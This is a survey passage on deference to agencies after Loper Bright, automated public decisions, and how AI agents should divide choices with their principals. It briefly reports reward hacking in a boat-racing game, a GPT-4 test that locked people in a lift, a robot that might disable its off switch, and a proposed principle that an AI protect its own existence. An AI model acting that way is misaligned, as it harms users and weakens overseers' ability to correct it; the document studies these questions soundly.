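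### What lower courts have done since 2024

Craig (2025) found in *The Impact of Loper Bright v. Raimondo* that courts cited *Loper Bright* more than 400 times in its first six months. Federal courts were already disagreeing about how to apply it. By July 2025, appeals courts also disagreed about how much weight to give agencies under *Skidmore*, according to Bloomberg Law's *Appeals Courts Wrestling With Agency Leeway After Chevron's End* (2025).

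Goodwin and Holm (2026), in *Loper in Practice in the Lower Courts*, examined the first 14 months for the Center for Progressive Reform, a group that favours regulation. Courts accepted agencies' readings of their statutes in 57% of the cases, compared with about 70% under *Chevron*. *De Novo Review Is Working* (2026), published by the Americans for Prosperity Foundation, a group on the other side, accepts the drop and calls it a success. Both groups can use the same number because it does not show whether judges in the additional cases agencies lost were correcting agencies' mistakes or making their own.

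The drop is uncertain because the older figure comes from cases that cited *Chevron* and the newer one from cases that applied *Loper Bright*, and people may now be bringing different challenges. One Justice Department lawyer said that win rates had stayed "pretty consistent", according to Thomson Reuters' *Loper Bright Has Not Yet Led to an Anti-Reg Tsunami*. Another told Lucero that appeal courts had mostly upheld agencies (*Courts Back Agencies Despite Loper Bright Ruling, DOJ Says*, 2026). Both lawyers work for the government, which gains if judges believe them.

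A dispute over solar power shows how little the change can matter in a single case. A federal statute gives benefits to power plants with a capacity of up to 80 megawatts. One developer planned a plant with panels that could produce 160 megawatts and equipment that could send only 80 to the grid. The federal energy regulator counted the plant's capacity as 80 megawatts. In 2023 the appeal court in Washington upheld that reading of the statute as reasonable under *Chevron*. The Supreme Court sent the case back after *Loper Bright*, and in September 2025 the appeal court upheld the same reading as "the best view of the statute", according to the newsletter Recasting Regulations (2025).

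Larger effects may come from how Congress and agencies adapt. Barczewski (2024), in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo and the Future of Agency Interpretations*, expected that agencies might write their interpretations more like judges and avoid expansive readings, while Congress might draft more specific statutes or delegate more openly. If so, agencies' win rates in court could return to 70% even though agencies had given up some power.

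### Vermeule and the common good

By the time *Chevron* was overruled, Vermeule had changed the basis of his theory. *Common Good Constitutionalism* (2022) argues that law exists to serve the common good, which includes peace, justice and the health and safety of the community, and that officials and judges should read legal texts in that light. The book treats *Riggs v. Palmer*, the 1889 New York decision that barred a murderer from inheriting from his victim, as an example of the tradition he wants to revive, although his 2006 advice would have led to the opposite result.

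Vermeule still supported deference, but justified it differently. He borrows from Aquinas the idea that general principles leave many details open, which someone with authority must fill in. For example, justice requires safe roads, but it does not determine whether the speed limit should be 60 or 65. In his view, a judge should accept the official choice if it is reasonable. He leaves open how a country should divide this work among courts, legislatures and agencies, because general principles do not settle that either.

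Vermeule's later theory therefore keeps the institutional argument, but in a smaller role. In 2006 he argued that judges should defer because they know too little to improve on the agency's answer. In the later theory they defer because someone else has the authority to choose, so even a very well-informed judge should defer. This makes the theory less dependent on evidence that nobody has. But it gives officials and judges a much vaguer standard to apply, the common good, and the best source of objections to that is Vermeule's earlier work. If ordinary judges could not be trusted to recognise an absurd result, he needs to explain how ordinary officials will recognise the common good, and who will stop them when they get it wrong.

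## 2018–2026: people or machines in public decisions

While lawyers argued over whether judges or agency officials should interpret statutes, governments were beginning to hand some decisions to software. Most of it used machine learning, in which a program finds patterns in past cases and uses them to predict something about new ones, such as whether a defendant will miss his trial. Coglianese (2023), in *Law and Empathy in the Automated State*, describes American states that used such tools to help award medical benefits. He also reports that the Veterans Administration adopted one to predict which veterans were at risk of suicide, because, as one of its psychiatrists put it, trained experts were "no good at it".

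### Comparing machines with actual officials

Critics objected that these programs were too complex to understand and prone to bias. Coglianese and Lai (2022), in *Algorithm v. Algorithm*, replied that government without them has the same faults. An algorithm is a series of steps for reaching a result, and on their account officials' brains and the procedures of courts, legislatures and agencies are algorithms too. Officials forget things, get tired, favour their own race and go along with the group. So a program should be compared with the people who do the job now rather than with a perfect decision-maker.

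Their companion chapter, *Assessing Automated Administration* (2022), turns this into a procedure for an agency:

1. Make sure there is enough money and expertise to build, test and maintain the system.
2. State the goal precisely, including how much of one aim to give up for another.
3. Check that usable records of many past cases exist.
4. Check that those cases resemble the ones the system will decide.
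5. Compare the system with the present process on accuracy, speed, cost and consistency, and on how it affects the people concerned and everyone else.
6. Plan how to justify the system to courts and the public, with more testing and consultation where the stakes are high.

*A Right to a Human Decision* (Huq 2020) describes a case that fits the procedure well. Flint, Michigan, had a very effective program for predicting which water pipes were defective. A pipe is either defective or not, and the city could check a prediction by digging. In 2018, under pressure from residents, the city dropped the program and went back to human decisions, and it then found defective pipes at a far lower rate. By Coglianese and Lai's test, this was a mistake. But a family told that its pipe was probably safe had some reason to want a person to look, since Flint officials had wrongly assured residents before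 that their water was safe. A better hit rate doesn't remove that doubt about legitimacy, though respecting it probably left more defective pipes in the ground for longer.

Coglianese and Lai are less careful when they argue for automation in general. After describing the Challenger explosion and the Bay of Pigs invasion, they write that the limits of human decision-making "almost singlehandedly make the case" for AI in government. This is single-institution analysis, the error their procedure is meant to prevent. They don't claim that AI would have averted these disasters, and by their own preconditions it could hardly have helped, because nobody had records of many similar invasions. They are more convincing about routine work. In The Regulatory Review's *Digital Versus Human Algorithms* (2022), they point to a backlog of as many as 35 million tax returns, which the government hoped to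 clear by hiring up to 10,000 people.

The need for a precise goal has also become easier to ignore. Earlier machine-learning programs could not optimize for "fairness" until someone had defined it mathematically, so people kept deciding vague questions. Today an official can ask a language model, in ordinary words, whether a decision was fair, and get an answer. Someone still has to decide how much accuracy to give up for equal treatment, a choice Hart and Sacks would have called free adaptation. An agency can now leave that choice to the software without noticing.

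### Is anyone owed a human decision?

Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman, lost federal housing assistance because an automated background check wrongly flagged her. Nobody found the mistake until one official took the trouble to investigate. Cases like hers make a right to a human decision attractive, and Huq examined four possible grounds for such a right.

Huq considered four grounds for a right to a human decision and concluded that none supports a general right. The first is accuracy, but machines often make fewer mistakes than people, and where they don't, Huq thought the remedy was a better machine. The second is that people should be able to take part in the decision and hear the reasons for it. Huq doubted that they get much of this now, since an untrained defendant may find a criminal court as hard to understand as a computer program. The third is that the state owes each person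 individual consideration and a reasoned judgement, but people don't always get these now, for example when police stop them in the street or the Supreme Court refuses to hear their case without giving reasons. The fourth is the wider effect on society, especially on who holds power.

Huq also questioned whether human decisions are more dignified. In a passage that Coglianese quotes in The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision*, he argues that it can be humiliating to have "one's flaws aired and evaluated by a powerful stranger". His argument is plausible for a claimant who gets five minutes in an overloaded welfare office, but less plausible for someone whose judge has listened for a week.

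Huq would not let machines make decisions that require moral judgement, or decisions where nothing measurable can stand in for what matters. Elsewhere he proposed a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision" that also respects privacy, equality and due process (fair procedure). In statistics, a tool is well calibrated if the risks it predicts match how often the predicted events happen. For example, of every 100 people it rates at a 20% risk, about 20 should do what it predicts.

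His exception for moral judgement may be wider than he intended. He counts bail and sentencing among the decisions machines could feasibly make, because they involve predicting crime. But predicting that a defendant has a 20% chance of reoffending doesn't settle whether to jail him. Someone still has to make a moral judgement about how many people can be jailed who would have done no harm, in order to prevent one burglary.

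*AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans* (Solove and Matsumi 2024) objects to the comparison itself. It argues that decisions about people involve emotional and moral considerations that algorithms are not ready to handle and may never be, and that relying on quantifiable data changes the nature of the decision. For example, a parole board that stops interviewing prisoners and instead adds up their disciplinary reports no longer asks whether a prisoner has changed. A study could find the new method more accurate only by using a measure of success that leaves out whether the prisoner has changed.

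Coglianese thinks existing American law requires less explanation from officials than people suppose. An official who fines a food company for storing food too warm must show that the thermometer is reliable, but need not explain how it works. Coglianese expects courts to accept a similar explanation of an AI system, covering its purpose, its data and the tests it passed. The analogy is good for measurements but weaker for predictions about a person. A company that doubts a thermometer can check it against another one, but a woman refused benefits because of a general pattern isn't told which fact counted against her, so she can't show that it was wrong. She has received what Hart and Sacks called a naked conclusion, supported only by evidence that the system is reliable.

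In *The Right to Contest AI* (2021), Kaminski and Urban therefore propose an individual right, modelled on due process, to challenge such decisions. Huq warns in Psyche's *What should you do when a machine's decision does you wrong?* that appeals can create more errors than they correct. Suppose a program grades 1,000 pupils and gives 40 too low a mark. A hundred families, mostly wealthy, appeal, but only ten have a real complaint. If the reviewers correct eight of those ten grades but also wrongly grant 20 of the other 90 appeals, the number of wrong grades rises from 40 to 52. Huq would rather review the performance of the whole system.

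The figures in this example are invented, but the risk is real where reviewers can be swayed. It is much smaller where the complaint is about a fact that anyone can check, as Taylor's was. She needed someone to correct her file, and an audit of the whole system two years later would have been little use to her.

Coglianese himself thinks that an automated government could lack empathy, and that people should still be able to speak to a human who acknowledges their situation. It might work well for software to calculate a benefit and an official to explain it. But if the official can't change the decision, the claimant receives sympathy without taking part in it, and Fuller thought taking part was what made a hearing worth having.

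### Language models as judges

Posner and Saran have tested language models on cases that real judges had already decided in experiments. According to Lawtee Blog's *Has the AI Inflection Point Arrived for the Legal Industry?*, their paper *Silicon Formalism* compared GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, with 61 American federal judges. The case concerned a passenger injured in a car accident while a friend was driving him. The researchers varied where the accident happened, how sympathetic the parties were, and whether the law was a strict rule or a looser standard. Unlike the judges, GPT-5 reached the legally correct answer every time.

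An earlier experiment shows what this kind of accuracy involves. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave GPT-4o, a 2024 model, a simulated war crimes appeal that 31 federal judges had already decided. The experiment varied how sympathetic the defendant seemed and whether the lower court had followed precedent. GPT-4o responded strongly to precedent and not to sympathy, while the judges did the reverse.

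Whether that favours the model depends on what one wants from a judge. Katz and Zamir (2026), in *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence*, describe a tension between following rules and taking account of the circumstances of a case. Vermeule's advice of 2006 favours the model, but Blackstone's doctor, who bled a man in the street to save him, would be safer with the judges. Posner did not conclude from his results that courts should switch. In an April 2026 lecture he said that language models were unlikely to replace human judges soon, according to University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*

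Models are also less uniform than these results suggest. *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?* (Wu 2026) used 20 models as simulated jurors and collected 432,000 decisions on controversial criminal cases. The political outlook assigned to a juror strongly affected the severity of its verdict, and emotional appeals by the defendant could backfire. Human jurors have political views too, but they differ from each other and lawyers can question them before trial. A court that used one model with one set of instructions would apply the same slant to every defendant.

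*Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support* (2026) tests language models for two human biases: the tendency to think victims more moral than other people and the tendency to be impressed by prestige. The models offered modest gains in fairness overall but showed an elevated bias towards victims. Results differed between models and between runs of the same model, and Claude Sonnet 4 (2025) sometimes refused to answer. The researchers advised against using the models to assist judges for now.

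All these experiments used written cases with the facts already settled, so they don't show whether a model could tell that a witness was lying or notice that a lawyer had left out an important document. The American Arbitration Association has kept to similar limits. Briefly's *All rise for JudgeGPT* reports that the association's "AI Arbitrator", which it built on OpenAI's models, drafts decisions only in disputes decided on documents. Arbitration is private ordering, so the parties can agree to such a system, whereas a criminal defendant has not chosen to be in court.

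### Bail and the outcomes nobody sees

The best-known comparison of judges and software is older and concerns bail. American judges decide whether an accused person waits for trial at home or in jail, mainly by predicting whether he will miss his court date or commit another crime. Jon Kleinberg and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, trained a program on several years of New York City cases. Coglianese and Lai report that the program could in principle have cut the number of people in jail by up to 42% without increasing crime, or cut crime substantially without jailing more people.

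Nobody knows what a jailed defendant would have done if he had gone free. If judges jail people who seem drunk and threatening in court, few of them will appear in the records of released defendants, and a program that uses only the paperwork will underestimate the risk they pose.

Kleinberg and his colleagues partly avoided this by using differences between judges. Suppose two judges each receive 100 similar defendants, and one releases 90 while the other releases 80. The outcomes of all 90 are known, so the researchers can have the program pick the ten riskiest and calculate how much crime there would have been if those ten had been in jail. They can then compare the remaining 80 with the 80 whom the stricter judge released. This test is fair as long as the court assigns cases more or less at random, but it works only for jailing more people. To estimate what would happen if the program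 released people whom even lenient judges had jailed, the researchers had to assume that those people would behave like similar defendants who went free.

Judges may also have been pursuing other aims. A judge might knowingly release a risky defendant because he is the only parent of two small children, which the program would count as a mistake. Kleinberg and his colleagues tested some of these other aims and found that the program could also reduce violent crime and racial disparities, which makes it harder to attribute the whole gap to judges' other aims. But their results come from a simulation. Dyevre (2026), in *Man and Machine*, reviewed research on courts' actual use of such tools and found "at most modest effects" on bail and sentencing.

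### When people can overrule the machine

The effects may be modest partly because judges can ignore the tool. Dowding and Taylor (2024), in *Algorithmic Decision-Making, Agency Costs, and Institution-Based Trust*, distinguish between systems that only make a recommendation, systems that decide unless a person intervenes, and systems that nobody can overrule in a particular case. They cite one experiment in which dermatologists and a program together identified skin cancers better than either did alone. In another, by Bennett Kleinberg and Bruno Verschuere, a program detected lies better than people did, and letting people overrule it made the results worse.

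The second pattern appears to be more common for decisions. *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone 2024) pooled the results of 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. People with AI did better than people alone, but on average slightly worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The losses were in decision tasks, while people and AI tended to gain from working together when creating something. Combinations also did well when the people alone were better than the AI alone, presumably because they could tell when its advice was bad. These experiments predate current models, so the averages are out of date. As models improve, though, more tasks will fall into the group where the AI is better alone and human corrections make the results worse.

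Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, found the same problem among working judges who could override a conventional risk score's recommendations in bail decisions. When they did, 90% of the judges were less accurate than the algorithm, and most of their overrides were no better than random. The other 10% were more accurate than the algorithm, and seemed to make better use of information it lacked and to react less to dramatic recent events.

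So limiting overrides looks better than banning them or allowing them freely, at least if the only aim is to predict misconduct before trial. Allowing only judges with a good record to override would keep most of the benefit, much as Aquinas allowed only some people to make exceptions to a law. But a court would then be ranking its judges by how well they predict misconduct, and the judge who released the parent of two children would lose her power to do so.

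### What the law expects of overseers

European law mostly relies on human involvement. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in 2018, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The article makes exceptions for contracts, consent and decisions that a statute authorises with suitable safeguards, and the GDPR as a whole does not cover criminal investigations. Tech Policy Press' *Human in the Loop Systems Are No Panacea for AI Accountability* points out that Article 22 gives no guidance on how to judge the quality of the human review.

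An agency can try to avoid a rule on "solely" automated decisions by having an official sign whatever the computer recommends. The EU's Court of Justice made this harder in 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. It held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court had drawn a similar line, allowing a judge to consider a risk score in sentencing as long as it was not the "determinative factor". Neither court could easily find out how much weight a decision-maker had given a score.

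Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk systems so that people can understand a system's limits, notice when they are relying on it too much, disregard its output and stop it. High-risk systems include those for deciding who gets public benefits and for helping judges apply the law. An amending law postponed these duties from August 2026 to December 2027 for such uses, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

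Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, examined 41 policies that require human oversight and concluded in 2022 that people are mostly unable to do what the policies expect of them. Worse, he argued, the promise of oversight can make a faulty system seem acceptable and let agencies blame the official at the end of the process. He proposed that before an agency uses a tool, it should have to show evidence that people can oversee that tool. This proposal is close to Leal's use of institutional capacities as a burden of proof.

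Article 14 mentions the tendency to rely too much on a machine, but knowing about that tendency doesn't enable an official to spot an error in the 200th file of the day. An agency could measure how often its officials catch errors by slipping 100 files with known errors into their ordinary work. If they caught only ten, their signatures on decisions would be a very weak safeguard.

### Effects on the institution itself

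Each of these studies compares a person's decision with a machine's and assumes that the court or agency around them stays the same. In *How AI Destroys Institutions*, Boston University law professors Hartzog and Silbey argue that it won't, and call AI a "death sentence" for institutions such as courts, universities and the press. In Vermeule's terms, this is a claim about dynamic effects.

They describe three ways this happens. People who leave tasks to AI lose their skills and stop passing them on to colleagues. Rules become hidden in software, where nobody can question them or decide that a case deserves an exception. And workers deal with each other less, so they lose the trust and shared purpose that helped the institution adapt.

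The evidence for these claims is uneven. On skills, Hartzog and Silbey cite a 2025 survey in which office workers reported making less mental effort when they used AI. Reduced effort is expected with any labour-saving tool, and it doesn't show that the workers had become less able. On trust, they cite a survey in which 42% of people who had received careless AI-written work from a colleague then thought that colleague less trustworthy. This shows that people dislike bad work, but not that an institution suffered lasting damage.

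Hartzog and Silbey's evidence on hidden rules is more serious. In the Netherlands, a software system wrongly accused about 30,000 parents of benefit fraud and left them without recourse. But Dutch officials and a very harsh repayment law were also to blame, so removing the software would not have been enough. Hartzog and Silbey also recall Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 disbelieved a computer's false warning of American missiles. His case is a good reason to keep a person in charge of nuclear weapons, where one mistake could kill millions. In bail decisions, however, the research suggests that most judges who override the computer are wrong to do so.

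Hartzog and Silbey admit that institutions were already fragile and ineffective, yet they expect AI to do harm "even in its most optimal deployments". To show that, they would have to compare an agency that uses AI with one that leaves people waiting years for an answer, which also reduces an institution's legitimacy. AI could also improve institutions over time. Coglianese expects automation to push legislatures into stating their goals more clearly, because machine learning needs a precise objective. He has no more evidence for this than Hartzog and Silbey have for decline, and language models weaken his argument because they accept vague instructions.

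Their point about skills matters even without good evidence, because the European rules depend on officials' skills. Suppose software decides nine in ten benefit claims and passes the hard ones to officials, who also check its work. Today's officials can do this because they spent years deciding ordinary claims. Their successors will lack that experience, and may be worse at deciding hard claims and noticing errors in easy ones. An agency that relies on human oversight may therefore need to have officials decide some ordinary claims as training, even if they make more mistakes than the software would.

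## 2017–2026: which choices an AI agent should make itself

An AI agent is an AI system that acts on a person's behalf. Unlike officials who let software decide benefit claims, people who give a task to an agent often don't know which decisions they have handed over, because many of the choices only appear once the work has begun. In *Aligning Artificial Intelligence to the Law*, Boeglin (2026) imagines a user who asks ChatGPT to book the best hotel in Speedway, Indiana, for 30 May 2027. The Indianapolis 500 takes place there that day, and the best room left costs $1,000. An equally good hotel in neighbouring Indianapolis is much cheaper. A racing fan may want the expensive room, while someone visiting an aunt would probably prefer to avoid the crowds.

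The agent can book a room, ask the user or decline the task. Asking looks safest, and OpenAI had ChatGPT's agent request permission before any consequential action when it launched in July 2025. Boeglin thinks this was sensible at an early stage but will not last. Users can't always answer in time, and an assistant that checks every choice saves them little work. So someone has to decide which choices the agent may make without asking its principal, the person or body it acts for and takes instructions from.

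### Instructions as incomplete contracts

*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compared this problem to that of incomplete contracts, which economists and lawyers have studied for decades. A complete contract would specify what a worker receives for every action in every possible situation. Nobody can write one, because people fail to foresee events, drafting takes time, and courts can't verify some of the facts that matter. Sometimes the parties leave a gap on purpose, because they expect to know more later or trust a judge to fill it. Even a promise to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 doesn't cover a hurricane that destroys the crop.

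Developers have the same difficulty with a reward function, the formula that scores an AI system's actions in training. OpenAI once rewarded a system for the points it scored in a boat-racing game. The system learned to circle the same targets for points and never finished the race. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield concluded that such gaps between the reward and the designer's goal are routine and largely unavoidable, so designers should plan for them. The same is true of instructions in ordinary language, such as "the best hotel".

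People handle gaps in their instructions better than the boat did. If a firm pays a worker to carry boxes across a room and a vase appears in her path, she walks around it, even though her contract doesn't mention vases. Courts and custom supply the contract's implied terms, and she can expect to lose money or her reputation if she ignores them. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield expect that AI systems will also need to draw on standards from outside their instructions. They doubt that developers could simply build in a community's values, because the right answer depends heavily on the situation. If the boxes contain equipment for trauma patients, people may not care about the vase, unless the patients also consider it sacred.

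In one economic model, the authority to make decisions that a contract doesn't cover should go to the party whose decisions would affect the joint result more. An owner has good reason to decide well because she keeps the profit. An AI agent has no money to gain or lose, so Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest rewarding it for the wider results of its work. For example, a developer could score a photo-labeling program on the bad publicity it causes as well as on its labels. That may make the program more careful, but it doesn't compensate anyone the program harms.

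Rewarding only what is easy to measure can also make an agent worse at the rest of its job. A garage that pays mechanics for each completed repair encourages them to recommend unnecessary repairs. An agent scored only on finding low prices may likewise ignore whether the goods arrive on time.

### When asking is worth it

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) presents a small mathematical model of the choice between acting and asking. A robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose an action and wait for a person to allow it or switch the robot off. The robot is designed to do what is best for the person, but it is uncertain what that is.

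Let U be the value of the action to the person and π(U) the probability that she allows it. The robot's gain from waiting is then:

E[π(U) × U] − max(E[U], 0)

E is the average over everything the robot thinks possible. The first term is what the robot expects from waiting. The second is the best it can do alone, either by acting or by switching itself off, where switching off is worth 0. If the person always decides correctly, the gain from waiting is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot thinks the action could turn out either good or bad.

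To use invented figures for the hotel example, suppose the agent thinks there is a 70% chance that the user is going to the race, and a non-refundable room in Speedway is worth +10 if he is and −20 if he isn't.

- Booking at once is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1.
- Booking nothing is worth 0.
- Asking a user who always answers correctly is worth 0.7 × 10 = 7, because he stops the bad booking.

Now suppose the user gives the wrong answer with probability e, perhaps because he doesn't read the question. Asking is then worth 7 × (1 − e) − 6 × e, or 7 − 13e. This is more than 1 as long as e is below about 0.46, so the agent should ask even a fairly careless user. If the delay reduces the value of asking by 2, the limit falls to about 0.31.

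The limit falls much further if the agent knows more. With a 95% chance that the user is going to the race, booking at once is worth 8.5 and asking is worth 9.5 − 10.5e. Asking is then better only if the user errs less than 10% of the time. Whether to ask therefore depends on the error rates of both the agent and the user, and a similar comparison of error rates applies to judges who override a statute's words.

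A user can err by approving a bad booking or by refusing a good one, and a single error rate does not distinguish the two. A user who approves everything stops no bookings, good or bad, so asking him is worth 1, the same as not asking. If he stops half of the bad bookings and none of the good ones, asking is worth 4. In the model of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, people err less when more is at stake, so a person who refuses the +10 room 27% of the time would accept the −20 room only 12% of the time, and asking her would be worth about 4.4.

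In the model, not asking can also be the better choice. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. The car knows what it should do and the toddler is a poor judge of driving, so showing him an off switch would be irresponsible.

This reasoning is dangerous if the agent is wrong about how much it knows. Suppose it is 95% sure about the race when the evidence justifies only 70%, and the user errs 15% of the time. The agent expects 8.5 from booking and about 7.9 from asking, so it books. At 70%, booking is actually worth 1 and asking about 5. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warned that an overconfident system will be hard to correct and an underconfident one will be of little use.

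The model assumes that the robot wants what the person wants, which in practice is often in doubt. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) makes explicit the further assumption that the person knows the value of the action and the robot doesn't. A traveller who has never heard of the race would not know its value either. The game also has only one round, and the person is the robot's only source of information. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with other sources might disable its switch, learn more and then decide for itself.

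The model also leaves out the agent's authority and the effects on other people. If a user has told the agent never to spend more than $300, it has no right to book a $1,000 room, even if the room would be worth +10 to the user. The calculation excludes any harm the booking does to a third person.

### What agents could learn from law

Some lawyers and computer scientists think the law already contains much of what is missing. Their field, legal alignment, uses legal rules, methods of interpretation and legal structures to guide how AI systems behave. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) divides the field into these three parts. An agent could obey the rules that would bind a person in its place, interpret unclear instructions as lawyers do, or copy legal relationships such as the one between client and adviser.

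Boeglin's main model is the American law of agency, which governs people who act for others. A human agent may do what she reasonably infers her principal wants, given his instructions and the facts she knows. She may also do whatever is usual or necessary to carry out the task. If she should realise that the instructions can be read in conflicting ways, she ordinarily has to ask before acting. She must not serve her own interests or a third party's. This rule would bar ChatGPT from choosing a hotel because it pays OpenAI a higher commission.

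These rules work fairly well for the hotel example. If the user's messages mention race tickets, the agent can reasonably infer that he wants to stay in Speedway. Without that evidence, "best hotel" has two plausible meanings with very different prices, so the agent should ask which he means. It needn't ask which of two similar $140 rooms he prefers. Boeglin adds that an agent should usually follow instructions even if it thinks something else would be better for the principal, with exceptions for people who can't make their own decisions.

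Training an AI system to follow an agent's duties does not make those duties legally enforceable against it, however. A human agent who breaks her duties may have to pay for the damage. American law doesn't currently treat an AI system as a legal agent, and Boeglin uses agency law as a model for training rather than as a source of liability. The user would need some other remedy against the company that made or supplied the system.

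Kolt and colleagues stress legitimacy more than skill. In a democracy, legal rules ideally come from public and accountable institutions, while companies write most of the present rules for AI systems. Kolt and colleagues describe legal alignment as a minimum that other methods should add to. That limit is sensible because the law usually doesn't determine which hotel an agent should book. An agent that works across borders also has to know whether to follow the law where the user lives, where the servers are, where the affected people are, or somewhere else.

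Caputo (2025), in *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, compares AI models to judges. Training data resembles precedent because both supply past patterns to apply to a new case. When several answers fit those patterns, judges use principles such as fairness to choose among them, and developers try to train models to do something similar. Caputo therefore thinks the long debate about how judges should decide can help developers.

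Comparing agents to judges is useful for finding methods, but it is a weaker reason to give an agent a judge's freedom. A judge hears both sides, publishes her reasons and can expect an appeal, while an agent that books hotels hears from one person and usually acts before anyone reviews its reasoning.

### Five readers of the same rule

Legal rules also need interpretation, and AI systems don't all interpret them alike. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) describes a test in which GPT-4 operated a lift under Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, which forbid a robot to let people come to harm. When told that a deadly virus had put the city under lockdown, the model locked a couple in the lift to protect them. Later it let them out under the same rule, because keeping them there seemed likely to do more harm.

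To measure the problem, He and colleagues turned 56 principles from Anthropic's 2023 constitution for its Claude models into rules, then asked five models from other companies whether responses in real chatbot conversations complied. For 20 of the rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations. The models failed to agree more than 85% of the time on a rule requiring a response to "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit".

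He and colleagues tested two legal remedies, one of which resembles the canons that judges use to read statutes. For that one, they took the five most disputed rules and gave the models one of 12 instructions on how to read them, for example narrowly or in light of their purpose. Across 5,000 conversations, disagreement was at or near its highest when the models had no instruction. But the effect varied by rule, and only a few instructions helped with the rule about humanity's benefit.

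The other remedy is to rewrite the rule, much as an agency clarifies a vague statute. One model judged conversations under each of the 12 ways of reading the rule, and another rewrote it to bring those judgments closer together. He and colleagues measured disagreement by entropy, which is 0 when all the judgments agree and rises as they divide. Rewriting "minimize overall threats to humanity" as "prioritize actions that reduce global risks and harm to humanity" reduced entropy from 0.413 to 0.033. Entropy fell below 0.1 for all five rewritten rules.

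These are large improvements in consistency, but rewording a rule to make it clearer may also change what it requires. For example, a response that must "discourage and oppose" slavery has to condemn it, while a response that must "not promote or condone" slavery can simply give the date of its abolition. Most of the seven people who checked the revisions saw no substantial change of meaning in the versions that He and colleagues selected. Even so, choosing between the two slavery wordings is partly a policy choice, and Hart and Sacks would have asked who had the authority to make it. He and colleagues accept that all five models could agree on an answer that the rule's author did not intend.

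### How Anthropic and OpenAI divide the choices

The developers of the leading commercial agents make most of these decisions first. In January 2026, Anthropic published a new constitution for Claude, which is much longer than the list of principles that He and colleagues studied. OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec, which it has revised several times. Both companies rank the people who may give instructions. The table shows the rankings in the constitution and in the late 2025 version of the Model Spec.

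| | Anthropic's constitution | OpenAI's Model Spec |
|---|---|---|
| The company that makes the model | Sets the outer limits, including a few absolute prohibitions | Sets rules that nobody else can override |
| A business that builds a product on it | An "operator", with roughly the standing of a trusted employer | A "developer", whose instructions rank below OpenAI's and above the user's |
| The user | Can adjust behaviour within what the operator allows | Can change defaults unless a higher instruction forbids it |
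| The model | Uses judgement in most cases that the others have not settled | Follows the purpose of its instructions and adjustable default guidelines |
| Long tasks | Should look for ways to ask without stopping work, and take special care before destructive actions | Should keep to an agreed scope that covers sub-goals, side effects and when to ask |

The two arrangements would often give the same result. A travel company could tell either model to recommend only its partner hotels, and the model should normally comply even if the company gives no reason. Neither developer lets a business use its model to deceive users in harmful ways.

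OpenAI and Anthropic differ more in how they explain the model's role. OpenAI starts from the rank of each instruction, while Anthropic generally prefers good judgement to strict rules and gives its reasons. Rules are more predictable and harder to argue around, but they fail in cases that nobody foresaw. Anthropic therefore reserves absolute rules for a few extreme dangers, such as help with biological weapons, where a mistake could be catastrophic. Vermeule chose a method for judges in a similar way, although he reached a much stricter conclusion.

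Anthropic also asks Claude, for now, to put human oversight ahead of its own wider ethical judgement, reasoning that training is imperfect and people can't yet verify whether a model's values are good enough to trust. Claude may object to an instruction or refuse to take part, but it should not deceive people or resist correction. Anthropic expects to allow more independent action as trust grows.

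Kolt and colleagues complain that developers' choices about such documents are often opaque and get too little public input or scrutiny. The charge of opacity is now only half true. Anyone can read both texts, but outsiders still know little about how the companies settled on them. The lack of public input and scrutiny is more serious. A user can choose another product and a business can negotiate, but agents also affect people who are not customers and have agreed to nothing. Jan Leike, who then worked on alignment at OpenAI, wrote in 2023 that technology companies were making such decisions "largely unilaterally" (quoted in Boeglin).

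Another institution would not necessarily do better. In an experiment that He and colleagues describe, Anthropic let about 1,000 American adults propose and vote on principles for a model. They submitted more than 1,100 statements, some of which contradicted each other, and one of which would have required the AI to protect its existence at all costs. The organisers had to filter the results, which gave them back part of the power they had meant to share. A legislature has a better claim to settle such questions, but it can't revise a statute every few months as models change. One reasonable division would leave technical defaults to developers and have legislators decide what agents may do to people who are not their users.

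### One purchasing agent under three tests

The works on legal alignment draw mostly on contract law, agency law and theories of judging. Hart and Sacks, Komesar and Vermeule developed their theories for human institutions, so we can apply them to an AI agent only by analogy. Suppose a company with 30 hotels has an AI agent buy its supplies. The company tells the agent to keep the hotels supplied at the lowest cost, from approved suppliers, with no order above $5,000.

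The off-switch calculation deals with many routine choices. If the agent has a 5% chance of buying the wrong detergent and a mistake would cost $20, the expected loss is $1, which isn't worth five minutes of a manager's time. If the agent has the same chance of error on a $4,000 carpet that the company can't return, the expected loss is $200, so the agent should ask, provided the manager is likely to spot the mistake.

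Hart and Sacks would ask whether a choice carries out or changes a purpose the company has already set. When the usual detergent is out of stock, the agent can work out an acceptable substitute from earlier orders, which is a small act of reasoned elaboration. But buying thinner towels, even if they cost less over their lifetime, trades guests' comfort for money. If the company has never decided how much comfort to give up, the agent would be making policy.

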